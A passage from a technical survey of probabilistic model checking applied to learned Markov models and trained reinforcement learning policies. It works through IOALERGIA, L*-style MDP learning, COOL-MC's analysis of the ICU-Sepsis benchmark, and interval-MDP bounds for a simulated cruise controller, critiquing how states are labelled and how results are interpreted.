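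A smaller ε can also separate nodes merely because the recordings end. In the example, 88% of the runs that reach 0, 0 continue with two more zeros, but none of those that reach 0, 0, 0 do, because the recordings stop after four labels. Applied literally, the formula counts this as a 0.88 difference in behaviour, so the two nodes fail the test at any ε below about 0.67. AALERGIA also assumes that the length of a recording does not depend on what happens in it. This assumption would fail if a robot's logger switched off whenever the robot bumped into something.

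### Systems with inputs

To learn an MDP, the algorithm also needs to know which actions somebody took. In Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, each trace alternates between outputs, which become the state labels, and inputs, which become the actions. Their algorithm, IOALERGIA, compares two nodes separately for each input. Suppose somebody tried an input n₁ times at one node and n₂ times at the other, and a particular output followed f₁ and f₂ times. The nodes pass if

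|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ · ln(2/ε))

for every input and output, and if their successors pass the same test. With counts of 100 and 90 and ε = 0.05, the margin is 0.28. Here a smaller ε leads to more merging, the reverse of AALERGIA. If nobody tried an input at one of the nodes, IOALERGIA assumes that there is no difference. The recordings should therefore come from a user who keeps trying every input in every state, for instance by choosing at random.

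One test of IOALERGIA used a simulated slot machine with three reels. The player chooses which reel to spin next and receives a prize that depends on the final symbols. For a game with up to four spins, the true model has 437 states. IOALERGIA learned a model with 436 states from 5,832 recorded games and one with 437 from 23,246. For ten spins, it learned a model with the correct number of states (1,727) from 72,250 games. With more data, the learned models' highest and lowest probabilities of winning each prize approached the true values.

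Inferring states was easy in this case because each label recorded the symbols on all three reels and the number of spins so far. After the algorithm grouped the nodes by label, it had few hidden differences left to find.

In a second version, the middle reel had two "bar" symbols that looked identical but affected the other reels differently. The true model had 510 states, but IOALERGIA again produced 437. When the first two reels show bars, the third reel also shows one with probability 0.05 or 0.30, depending on which bar is on the middle reel. The four-spin learned model had one state for both cases and gave this probability as 0.071.

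Mao and colleagues compare the learned model's 0.071 with the true maximum of 0.30, which is the right comparison for a worst-case requirement. If the chance of a third bar must never exceed 0.1, the learned model passes but the machine fails. But for a player who cannot tell the bars apart, 0.071 is close to correct. If the first reel stopped on a bar before the middle one did, the 0.05 case is nine times as likely as the 0.30 case, so the average is 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.30 = 0.075.

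### Choosing the inputs during learning

AALERGIA and IOALERGIA are passive algorithms, which learn from whatever recordings they receive. An active algorithm runs the system itself and chooses the inputs, so it can collect more data where it has little. Most active methods extend L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for automata without probabilities. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) describes the two kinds of query that L* uses. A membership query checks whether the automaton should accept a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a candidate automaton accepts exactly the sequences it should, and returns a counterexample if it does not.

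*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapts L\* to MDPs. It replaces membership queries with queries for the probabilities of the next output after a given sequence of inputs and outputs. It defines two traces as leading to the same state exactly when they end in the same output and every possible continuation gives the same output probabilities after both.

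The algorithm stores what it has found in a table. Each row is a trace, and each column is a continuation to try. Part of the table for a faulty coffee machine looks like this:

| Trace so far | After pressing the button | After inserting a coin |
|---|---|---|
| init | init: 1 | beep: 1 |
| init, coin, beep | coffee: 0.8, init: 0.2 | beep: 1 |
| init, coin, beep, button, coffee | init: 1 | beep: 1 |

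The first and third rows have the same responses and are separate states only because their last outputs differ. The trace "init, button, init" has the same responses and the same last output as the first row, so it leads to the same state. Pressing the button without paying therefore leaves the model in its initial state.

If extending a trace by one step leads to a row that matches no existing state, the algorithm adds a state. If two traces look like the same state but their extensions behave differently, it adds a column that separates them. Once neither happens, it builds an MDP and submits an equivalence query. Any counterexample leads to at least one new state. If the answers to queries are exact, the process ends with the smallest correct model.

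Nobody can give exact answers about a real machine, so a second version of the algorithm estimates them from repeated tests. It converges to the correct model as the number of tests grows without limit. In Tappler and colleagues' experiments, it produced more accurate models than IOALERGIA from about the same amount of data.

The tests must be repeated many times. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the machine's 0.8 probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 presses of the button after a coin. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, point out that these methods often reset the system, so they collect far more samples near the initial state than elsewhere. If only one run in a hundred reaches some state, 740 observations there require about 74,000 runs, all of which pass through the initial state. Active learning also needs a system that people can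 safely experiment on, so it can't be used to test how a delivery robot behaves just before it hits someone.

### What an inferred state means

Each inferred state takes its label from the recordings. If the robot logs "collision" whenever its bumper closes, then every state labelled "collision" stands for a closed bumper, and `P=? [ F "collision" ]` asks for the probability that the bumper eventually closes. The label is as reliable as the bumper sensor. Because they come with labels, inferred states are easier to interpret than clusters of unlabelled sensor readings.

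The differences between states with the same label are harder to interpret. Suppose the algorithm returns two states labelled "near", and a collision follows immediately with probability 0.02 from one and 0.15 from the other. The second might stand for meetings in a narrow corridor, or for moments when the robot is carrying something heavy. The model contains only the label, the probabilities and the sequences of labels that lead to each state. To learn more, an engineer has to find the matching moments in the recordings and look at other data the robot stored, such as video.

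An engineer also cannot write a property about the corridor directly, because the model has no label for it. The closest formula is `"near" & P>0.1 [ X "collision" ]`, which is true in the second state and false in the first. This formula selects the state by its risk, so the engineer cannot use it to find out whether corridors are risky. An engineer who suspects that corridors are risky would do better to add "in corridor" to the log and learn the model again.

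Some distinctions that matter to people will not appear as separate states. For example, a robot near a nurse and a robot near a patient on crutches share a state if the same labels follow both with the same probabilities. Merging them does no harm when calculating the risk of a collision. It could matter a great deal for the risk of injury, but the log contains no label for injuries.

Mao and colleagues show that, for any LTL formula, IOALERGIA's minimum and maximum probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, provided that a deterministic MDP generated the data. They note that similar results do not hold for PCTL. This is because PCTL formulas can have probability thresholds inside them, as the formula that separates the two "near" states does. If the true probability of a collision from the second "near" state were exactly 0.1, the estimate would keep falling above and below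 0.1 however much data arrived. The inner formula `P>0.1 [ X "collision" ]` would switch between true and false, and an outer formula that depends on it could jump between very different values.

### Learning a model or counting runs

If people can run the system many times, they may not need a model. With statistical model checking, they can estimate the risk of a collision within four steps by running the robot repeatedly and counting the runs that contain one.

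In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues compared it with AALERGIA and their own genetic algorithm. They used randomly generated Markov chains and models from PRISM's benchmark collection, including the message-hiding protocol and a design for reliable computation with faulty logic gates. They knew the true probabilities, so they measured each method's relative error. They gave every method the same time limit, which ranged from 30 seconds to 30 minutes.

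Statistical model checking was "significantly more accurate" than checking learned models. Learning worked well when the true model was small, such as a random chain with eight states, but the results for some larger systems were far from the true values. The genetic algorithm usually did better than AALERGIA. For some systems, the error of the learned models went up and down as the data grew, so a user who did not know the true value could not tell when to stop collecting runs.

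Giving the methods equal time probably favours counting. The runs came from fast simulations, and the learning programs also spent time building and merging trees, so counting could use more runs. If each run of a real machine took ten minutes, both methods would have nearly the same number of runs. The gap might then be smaller, although merging would still add an error that counting does not have.

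A leader election protocol in the study shows this error clearly. A group of computers elects a leader in rounds, and the true probability of having a leader within L rounds jumps as L increases. In the learned model, this probability rises smoothly and is far from the true value for L of 3, 4 and 5, while the counts match the true values. Merging successive rounds into one state would explain the smooth rise, since every round would then have the same chance of success.

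Learning and counting both fail on very rare events. In a file-transfer protocol whose failures were extremely unlikely, the learned models gave failure a probability of 0 because no recorded run contained one. Learning took days on a contract-signing protocol with dozens of integer variables, but only seconds after the researchers replaced the raw values with a coarser abstraction. Finding a suitable abstraction was difficult, and their method LAR, from the paper with the 100 traces, attempts to automate this. It starts with the condition named in the requirement, learns a chain over it, and adds conditions when further runs of the system do not support an apparent violation.

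The main argument for learning is that it can answer questions that counting over finite runs cannot, such as whether something happens infinitely often, or whether it eventually happens when there is no time limit. PRISM can compute both from a learned chain. But the answers depend on the loops that merging created, as the 100 traces show. After the merge, the chain leaves the label 0 with probability 12/190 at each step. Over the two steps that follow 0, 0 in the recordings, the probability of leaving is 1 − (178/190)², or 12.2%, which agrees well with the 12 runs out of 100 that reached the label 1. With no time limit, the same chain gives a probability of 1. No recording is longer than four labels, so the claim that every sender is eventually exposed comes entirely from the assumption that the risk stays the same at every later step.

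The second argument for learning a model is that it can be reused. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared learning with statistical model checking in *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective*, and found that learning took considerably less work per question when the user had many questions. The accuracy results were mixed. Merging states pools evidence from different parts of the runs, which can smooth out chance variation in the data, but in some cases the learned model was less accurate than the counts. Engineers can also use a learned model to generate tests or to build a runtime monitor.

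A model checker can also use a learned MDP to calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of an outcome over all policies for choosing inputs, including policies nobody has tried. The estimates for rarely used inputs will be poor, however. Counting outcomes in recorded runs gives a result only for the policy that generated those runs.

Counting is not possible when nobody can restart the system. Some algorithms instead learn from one long recording and use the last few observations as the state. The number of observations they use depends on how much a longer history improves the prediction of the next one. These states are easy to describe, for example as "the last two readings were high".

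Wang, Sun and colleagues tried this on simulated gene networks and called the learned models reasonably precise, with mean squared errors in the long-run probabilities below 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is less impressive for the largest networks, whose 1,024 states have an average probability of about 0.001. Even the smallest error reported for networks of this size corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.0002 per state, roughly a fifth of the average.

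They also learned models of three sensors in a working water-treatment testbed and tested them on 7,000 readings from another day. The models gave the next reading an average probability (geometric mean) above 0.97 for two sensors and 0.99 for the third. But these readings change slowly, so a model can score well by predicting that the next one will be the same. If a two-valued reading changed at random once in 200 steps on average, a model based only on this rate would score 0.97. A safety requirement for the plant would concern the rare moments when a value leaves its permitted range, and those moments hardly affect the score.

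## Labelling the states a trained policy visits

An engineer with an MDP of the environment can find out how a trained policy behaves in it without recording any runs. A program can build the induced Markov chain by running the policy's neural network on one state after another.

### Building the induced chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present an open-source tool that connects neural network policies to Storm. It takes an MDP in PRISM's language, a trained policy and a PCTL property. In its current form it works as follows:

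1. COOL-MC starts in the MDP's initial state.
2. It runs the network on the features of that state, such as a taxi's position and fuel level, and notes the action that comes out.
3. It adds the states that this action can lead to, with their probabilities from the MDP, and ignores all other actions.
4. It labels the state by applying the user's rules to its features.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every new state until none is left, and then passes the chain to Storm.

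Whether a policy can be checked depends far more on the number of reachable states than on the size of the network, because COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs. In a taxi benchmark, the MDP has 8,576 states and the trained policy visits 252 of them. In a game of avoiding obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy still reaches about a million states, but the number of transitions falls from 118.6 million in the full MDP to 29.3 million in the induced chain. Storm could check this chain, although it had run out of memory on the full MDP. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the induced chain was too large.

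The policy must be memoryless, and there must be finitely many states and actions. If the network chooses an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). The computed probability therefore describes the network together with this rule, and a product that handled unavailable actions differently would need its own check.

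In that study, large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, and COOL-MC checked the results. In one case, after a round of edits, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states in a test set but violated a safety requirement about fuel reserves that it had met before the edits. A high rate of correct actions therefore can't replace the check, because a few wrong actions are enough to violate a requirement if many runs pass through the states where they occur.

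### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a policy that gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. The first version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead keep every action that has a probability above zero and weight its outcomes accordingly:

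P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′.

Suppose the robot on its way to the charging dock slows down with probability 0.75 when it is near a person, and carries on with probability 0.25. Its risk of colliding from the state "near" is 0.75 · 0.02 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.04, which gives a risk of 0.026 for the whole trip. A tool that followed only the most likely action would model the robot as always slowing down, and would compute a risk of 0.013 for the trip.

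Gross and Spieker found a much larger gap in a model of the video game *Crazy Climber*, in which a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of ever being hit was 0 when the player always took the policy's most likely action and 1 when it followed the policy's actual action probabilities. The query has no time limit, so even rare dangerous actions lead to a hit eventually. The exact chain had five times as many states (40,960) and took nine times as long to build and check.

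### Clusters of patients as states

The states in these games have variables, such as position or fuel level, that a labelling rule can use directly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a model whose states are harder to interpret. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model is ICU-Sepsis, a reinforcement learning benchmark that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) introduced in *ICU-Sepsis*. They built it from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care between 2001 and 2012.

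Choudhary and colleagues cut each hospital stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 47 features, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, severity scores and recent drug doses. They grouped similar blocks using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treated each cluster as a state. An action combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting what followed each action in each cluster.

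Of the benchmark's 716 states, 713 are clusters and three mark the end of a stay (survival, death and a final state that follows both), although Gross describes all 716 as patient conditions. He adds an artificial start state, from which runs move to each cluster as often as patients in the data began there. Storm's results are therefore averages over all arriving patients.

The labels "survived" and "died" come directly from the records. They refer to the patient's condition after 90 days, so `F "died"` includes patients who left intensive care alive and died a month later. Labels for anything that happens during treatment take more work, because the PRISM file identifies each cluster only by an integer. Gross explains that the file omits the 47 features because including them made it several gigabytes long, and model checkers ran out of memory while loading it.

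COOL-MC therefore keeps the features outside the model. For example, when it reaches state 212, it looks up the cluster's centre and applies the labelling rules to it. The centre is the average of each feature over all blocks in the cluster. A cluster is labelled "high_sofa" if its average SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems, is above the 75th percentile. Similar rules define high lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) as the top quarter and low blood pressure as the bottom quarter.

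### What Storm computed

Gross first had Storm calculate the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies. The table gives the bounds he reports.

| Event | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The patient survives | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| The patient survives without entering a high_sofa state | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| The patient dies without entering a high_sofa state | 0.0504 | |
| The patient enters a high_sofa state | 0.4428 | |
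| The patient enters a state with low blood pressure | 0.5274 | |
| The patient enters a state with high SOFA and high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| The patient enters a state with high SOFA and low blood pressure | 0.1865 | |

Gross calls several of the minimums "unavoidable" and treats them as limits on what treatment can achieve in this model. He draws no medical conclusions from them, writing that medical interpretation is outside his expertise, and he repeats Choudhary and colleagues' warning against using the benchmark to guide patient treatment.

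Each bound may need a different policy. The policy that minimises the probability of entering a high_sofa state, at 0.4428, keeps 55.72% of patients out of those states. If every stay ends in survival or death, these patients either survive or die without entering one. At most 46.67% of patients can survive without entering one, so at least 9.05% die without entering one under this policy. Another policy could reduce that figure to 5.04%. A patient who dies before entering a high_sofa state counts as having avoided high severity, so the policy that gives the 0.4428 is not necessarily one that a doctor would want.

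### Does a cluster centre describe the patients?

Stays last 13.27 blocks on average, so the data contain about 225,000 blocks, or roughly 300 for each of the 713 clusters. The label "high_sofa" describes a cluster's centre, which is the average of its blocks. K-means compares blocks on all 47 features, so two patients with similar ages, laboratory values and drug doses can share a cluster even if their SOFA scores differ considerably.

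Suppose the cut-off is 9.5, and a cluster contains 180 blocks with a score of 7 and 120 with a score of 12. The average is 9, so COOL-MC does not label the cluster high_sofa, even though 40% of its blocks are above the cut-off. In the model, a patient can pass through this cluster and still count as never having been severely ill. The opposite error happens when a cluster's average is just above the cut-off, because its low-scoring blocks are labelled high_sofa too. The two errors may not cancel out, because their effects depend on how often runs visit each cluster and on whether the same patients reach a labelled cluster anyway.

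Combined labels are even less reliable. A cluster can have a high average SOFA score because of half its patients and a high average lactate because of the other half. COOL-MC would then give the cluster both labels, and the formula for combined organ and metabolic distress would count every patient who passes through it, though few have both problems.

Anyone with access to MIMIC-III could measure how serious this is by calculating the share of blocks in each cluster that are above the cut-off. An engineer could then use two labels, such as "surely_high" for clusters where at least 95% of blocks are above it and "possibly_high" for those where at least 5% are. If Storm returned similar probabilities for both, using the average would hardly affect the result. The public benchmark alone does not allow this test because it contains only the cluster centres. Choudhary and colleagues published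 summaries instead of records partly to protect patients' privacy.

The cluster centres allow a consistency check. One of the 47 features is the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. If the policy gives no fluid in one state, this feature should be close to zero in the next state, and after the maximum dose it should be high. An engineer can compare the dose with the next state's fluid value for every transition in the induced chain. Frequent mismatches would mean that the clusters mix patients with different doses, or that the feature covers a different period than its description implies.

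The clusters also depend on the random starting points that k-means uses. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of the model with different starting points, found no significant differences in their properties, and fixed one version as the benchmark. This suggests that the survival figures are stable, but the labels could still vary, because a patient near the cut-off may fall in a labelled cluster in one version and an unlabelled one in another. Repeating the query for high_sofa on all 30 versions would show how much the result of 0.4428 varies.

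### Percentiles and clinical thresholds

Because the cut-off is the 75th percentile, about a quarter of the clusters get the label high_sofa, however ill the patients are. A model built the same way for a hospital that admitted only mild cases would also label about a quarter of its clusters "high". The percentile gives every cluster the same weight, so a cluster that patients rarely visit affects the cut-off as much as a common one. Comparing the 0.4428 with the same figure from another hospital would be meaningless unless both used the same score as the cut-off.

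The usual recommendation in sepsis is to keep the mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above, but the 25th percentile of the cluster averages need not equal that value. Jeter and colleagues cited the 65 mmHg target in a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, the sepsis model whose design ICU-Sepsis follows. The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They argued that the best pressure is still uncertain, that trials have found no difference in mortality between targets, and that patients probably need individual targets.

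This is a good argument against rewarding a policy for reaching 65 mmHg, but it matters less for a label, which only has to describe the state in a way people can check. A doctor can understand "average pressure below 65 mmHg" even if they would set a different target for a particular patient. To understand "bottom quarter of clusters", they would need someone to look up the corresponding pressure first.

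### Patients who arrive severely ill

Gross takes the 0.4428 to mean that severe organ dysfunction is "largely unavoidable", even under the best possible policy. But the formula `F "high_sofa"` is also true of a run whose first cluster already has the label. The artificial start state sends patients to first clusters in the same proportions as in the data, so the 0.4428 should include everyone who was severely ill on arrival. Treatment cannot prevent a condition a patient already has, so the bound holds for these patients but is uninformative.

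Let a be the share of patients who start in a high_sofa cluster, and r the lowest achievable probability that one of the others enters such a cluster later. Then

0.4428 = a + (1 − a) · r

If a is 0.1, then r is 0.38, and treatment leaves a large risk of deterioration. If a is 0.25, as it would be if patients arrived evenly across the clusters, r is 0.26. If a is 0.4, r is only 0.07, and nearly all of the "unavoidable" organ dysfunction was present before treatment began. Gross does not report a, so his figure is compatible with all three values.

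Finding a takes very little work. The benchmark includes the arrival probabilities as a table, and econirl, a Python library, packages them with the average SOFA score of each cluster. This short program adds up the arrival probabilities of the top quarter:

```
import numpy as np
from econirl.datasets.icu_sepsis import load_icu_sepsis_mdp
mdp = load_icu_sepsis_mdp()
sofa = mdp["sofa_scores"][:713]
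arrive = mdp["initial_distribution"][:713]
print(arrive[sofa > np.quantile(sofa, 0.75)].sum())
```

The same correction applies to most of the other bounds. A patient who arrives with low blood pressure counts towards the 0.5274. A patient who arrives in a high_sofa cluster can never count towards survival without high severity, so the maximum of 0.4667 also depends on patients' condition on arrival.

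### What "any policy" covers

The bounds hold for every policy that the MDP permits, but its actions cover only fluids and vasopressors. Earlier antibiotics might still prevent a complication that no combination of these can. Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, criticise existing sepsis research for outdated data and limited coverage of treatments. Their data set, with 35,239 patients from the newer MIMIC-IV database, also includes antibiotics and mechanical ventilation.

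Choudhary and colleagues also kept only those actions that clinicians had taken more than 20 times in a given cluster, so that each transition probability is estimated from a reasonable number of cases. The model therefore contains no very bad treatments. Choosing among all 25 actions at random gives a survival probability of 0.78 in the model, the same as the clinicians' own policy. The minimum of 0.633 is the lowest survival probability a policy can produce using treatments that were common in each cluster, and a doctor who used other treatments could presumably do worse.

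The maximum depends heavily on this cut-off. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered it from 20 to 5, the value used for the AI Clinician, the best achievable survival rose from 0.88 to 0.96, and the average stay under the best policy rose from 11 blocks to 25. They suspect that the optimal policy exploits rare actions that preceded good outcomes by chance. That increase of 0.08 in survival is nearly as large as the gap of 0.10 between the clinicians' policy and the optimal one. Storm would compute either maximum with equal precision, but 0.96 is hardly credible, given that 77% of the patients in the data survived.

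### Labels for the policy's actions

Gross then trained a neural network and checked the chain it induces. The network first learned to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had calculated. It was then trained on 25,000 simulated patients, while a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The trained policy's survival probability is 0.8751, equal to the maximum over all policies. This is expected, since training allowed only optimal actions. The check would have revealed a failure to learn those actions, but it does not show that reinforcement learning discovered a good treatment.

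The check also covers very few inputs. The network has about 800,000 weights and was trained only on the 713 cluster centres, so it could have memorised the right action for each. A real patient's measurements will almost never match a centre exactly. A hospital could assign each patient to the nearest cluster, but then a table of 713 actions could replace the network. If the hospital instead gave the network the patient's own measurements, the network might choose an action that nobody had checked.

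A feature of the original COOL-MC could help here. Gross and colleagues studied a taxi whose fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool keeps every action that the policy would choose at any of the three. This produces an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probabilities. An engineer with access to the records could treat a cluster the same way by running the network on each of its roughly 300 blocks and keeping every action it chooses. The resulting bounds would cover the network's behaviour on the individual patients as well as on their average, though the transition probabilities would still be those of the whole cluster.

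COOL-MC can also label each state in the induced chain with the action the network chooses there. For example, "fl4_vp0" means the maximum dose of fluid and no vasopressor. Storm calculated that 54% of patients reach a state with this label, and 10% reach one with the maximum dose of both. About 22% survive without ever reaching a state in which the policy gives fluid or a vasopressor.

These labels can be used to check for abrupt changes in the vasopressor dose. Choudhary and colleagues warn that a policy that depends only on the current state may make such changes, which can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. If "vp0" stands for no vasopressor and "vp4" for the maximum dose, the query `P=? [ F ("vp0" & X "vp4") ]` gives the probability that the dose jumps from zero to the maximum between two consecutive blocks.

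An action label records what the network chose, which may differ from what the model simulates. In ICU-Sepsis, an action that clinicians took 20 times or fewer in a cluster is given the average effect of the cluster's more common actions. If a cluster has only one common action, all 25 actions have the same transition probabilities and all count as optimal. The network could then choose the maximum dose of both drugs without lowering the modelled chance of survival, and the label "fl4_vp4" would name a treatment that those patients hardly ever received. Before relying on action labels, an engineer should check that each labelled action is on the benchmark's list of common actions for its cluster.

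### Labels for what the network relies on

COOL-MC can also create labels that describe the network itself. It shuffles the values of one feature at a time between states and measures how much the network's choices change. The feature with the largest effect in a state becomes that state's label. In 93.4% of states, the label was the fluid dose of the previous four hours. Gross also removed each feature in turn from the network's input and had Storm recompute survival, and the previous fluid dose again had the largest effect.

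Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose without using the patient's condition, and that it could fail where dose and condition are less closely related than in the training data. The concern is reasonable, but the results also have a less worrying explanation. On the cluster centres, the network reproduces an optimal policy that Storm calculated from integers, without any features. The network only has to identify which cluster a state belongs to, and the previous dose may be the feature that best distinguishes the clusters. Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist, such as one in deep shock who has had no fluid.

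To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test the network on real patients who received the same previous dose but whose conditions differ. If it gave them all the same treatment, Gross's interpretation would be right.

Storm also computed a probability of 1 that a patient reaches a state where the previous dose is the most important feature, but this may only reflect how the artificial start state is labelled. Every run begins in that state, and COOL-MC labels it like any other. If it has the previous-dose label, the formula is true before the run reaches any patient data. The start state does have at least one accidental label, `"fl0_vp0"`. The formula for survival without treatment, `"fl0_vp0" U "survived"`, requires that label from the first state, so its probability would be 0 instead of 0.2159 if the start state lacked it. An engineer can avoid this problem by starting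 the formula one step later with X, or by forbidding labels on the start state.

### Objections to the clustered states

Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's transition probabilities fit the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data, and their average stay was 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42.

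This agreement is little evidence that the clusters are good, because any Markov chain built by counting transitions reproduces these two averages for the data it came from, however badly its states describe the patients. For example, suppose the model had a single cluster for all patients. With 22.5% mortality and 14.42 blocks per stay, the probability of dying would be 0.225 / 14.42 = 0.0156 per block, and that of leaving alive 0.775 / 14.42 = 0.0537. The simulated mortality would then be 0.0156 / (0.0156 + 0.0537), or 22.5%, and the average stay would be 14.42 blocks. A more demanding test would compare the model with the data on something that counting does not guarantee, such as the share of patients who are severely ill on their fifth block and still alive on their tenth, preferably in records not used to build the model.

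ICU-Sepsis only partly passes even the easy test. Under the clinicians' policy, survival in the model is 0.78, close to the 0.77 in the data, but the average stay is 9.22 blocks when it should be 13.27. Counting alone would have reproduced the average, so the shortfall probably comes from later steps, such as the removal of rare actions. A patient with a shorter stay has fewer chances to enter a high_sofa state, so the model's probabilities of complications are likely to be too low.

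Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise between the available data and the need to capture rapid changes. They also point out that Jeter and colleagues tested a different model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, so the results do not show how the AI Clinician behaves. They say the AI Clinician is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

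Two other studies raise doubts about the states and the actions. Raghu's *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2019) compared several ways of representing a patient's state and found that including information about time led to better policies. This suggests that current measurements leave out something relevant about the patient's history, which would violate the Markov property. Park, Sivaraman and Perer's *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tried to predict changes in sepsis severity and found that knowing the clinicians' actions did not significantly improve the predictions. If treatment has so little visible effect in such records, part of the range between 0.633 and 0.8751 may come from chance differences between small groups of patients.

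## Continuous states and the internal states of neural networks

COOL-MC runs a policy's network on one state at a time, so it can't cover continuous states, where there are infinitely many speeds and positions. ICU-Sepsis avoids the problem by grouping patients, but its labels then describe only the average of each group. If the physics of a system is known, an engineer can do better by dividing the states into regions and giving each region labels that hold at every point in it. These regions keep a physical meaning, such as "3 to 4 metres behind the car in front". The vectors inside a neural network have no such meaning, so their labels have to come from another source.

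### Regions of physical states

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an upper bound on the probability that a policy reaches a failure state within a fixed number of steps. The policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability. The engineer supplies equations for what each action does, and these leave nothing to chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The method has six steps:

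1. Start with a region that contains every permitted initial state. Regions are shapes with flat sides, such as rectangles or octagons.
2. For each action, use an optimiser to find the network's lowest and highest output over the region. Convert these into a lower and an upper bound on the probability of choosing that action.
3. If the bounds for some action are too far apart, split the region and return to step 2. The program samples 1,000 points to find a cut that separates places where the action is likely from places where it is unlikely.
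4. For each piece and each action, calculate a region that contains every state the action can lead to.
5. Label the new region "fail" if even one point in it is a failure state.
6. Repeat this for the new regions until the step limit. An extension of PRISM then computes the highest probability of reaching "fail" that the bounds permit.

PRISM solves an interval MDP, a model whose transitions have ranges of probabilities. Suppose the docking robot slows down near a person with probability 0.6 in some positions and 0.9 in others. If all these positions belong to one region, the risk of colliding from "near" is between 0.028 and 0.052. The risk for the whole trip is between 0.018 and 0.034, and the tool would report the upper bound, 0.034.

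Each approximation, including the labels, can only raise the result, so the true probability is never above the bound. For example, a region that contains both failures and near misses counts as a failure. For a desirable event, an engineer has to reverse the rule. To prove that the robot docks with probability at least 0.9, the engineer should label a region "docked" only if every point in it is docked, and have the tool compute the lowest probability.

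The paper's formula for the upper bound on an action's probability is wrong. The network turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of the exponentials for all actions. An action's probability is therefore highest when its own output is at its maximum and the others are at their minimums. For the other actions, the printed formula uses 1 minus the minimum instead of the minimum itself. If one action's output ranges from 1 to 2 and the only other action's output ranges from −1 to 0, the first action's probability is between 0.73 and 0.95, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.5. This is probably a misprint, but the published results are valid only if the program uses the correct formula.

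### A bound for a cruise controller

In one of Bacci and Parker's benchmarks, a controlled car follows another car that drives at a constant 28 m/s. The controlled car starts 3 to 10 metres behind at 26 to 32 m/s, and at each step its policy chooses between accelerating and braking at 1 m/s². It fails if it passes the position of the car in front. The table gives some of the bounds for seven steps. "Spread" is the largest gap between the probability bounds that the program accepts without splitting a region. "Reuse" means that the program replaces a new region with an earlier one that contains it, which saves time.

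| Shape | Spread | Reuse | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 0.040 | 176 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | No | 0.12 | 52 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |

The rows all describe the same benchmark. If they also describe the same trained policy, its true failure probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is almost entirely due to coarse regions. A bound above the permitted limit therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe. In another benchmark, a policy has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Analysis with large rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the failure probability, and analysis with octagons proved that this probability was 0.

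The 0.031 bound also covers less than a second of driving. A car that starts 3 metres behind the car in front at 32 metres per second is closing the gap at 4 metres per second. Even with constant braking, it would need 8 metres to match the other car's speed, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds under any policy. The bound covers this starting position, so the seven steps must last less than 0.84 seconds, or the bound would have to be 1. The label "fail" is accurate and the bound may well be sound, but the result does not mean "a 3% risk of a crash". The tool could not check longer periods, because seven steps was typically the most it could check in three hours.

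The method also needs equations for the environment, and it assumes that the policy receives the true state. *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021) uses recorded trips of a wheeled robot instead of equations. It assigns each moment of a trip to one of five states according to risk. The robot is in the "negligible-risk" state when the nearest obstacle is more than 3 metres away, in the next state at 2 to 3 metres, and so on up to "catastrophic failure". It then counts the transitions between states, as ProbGuard does.

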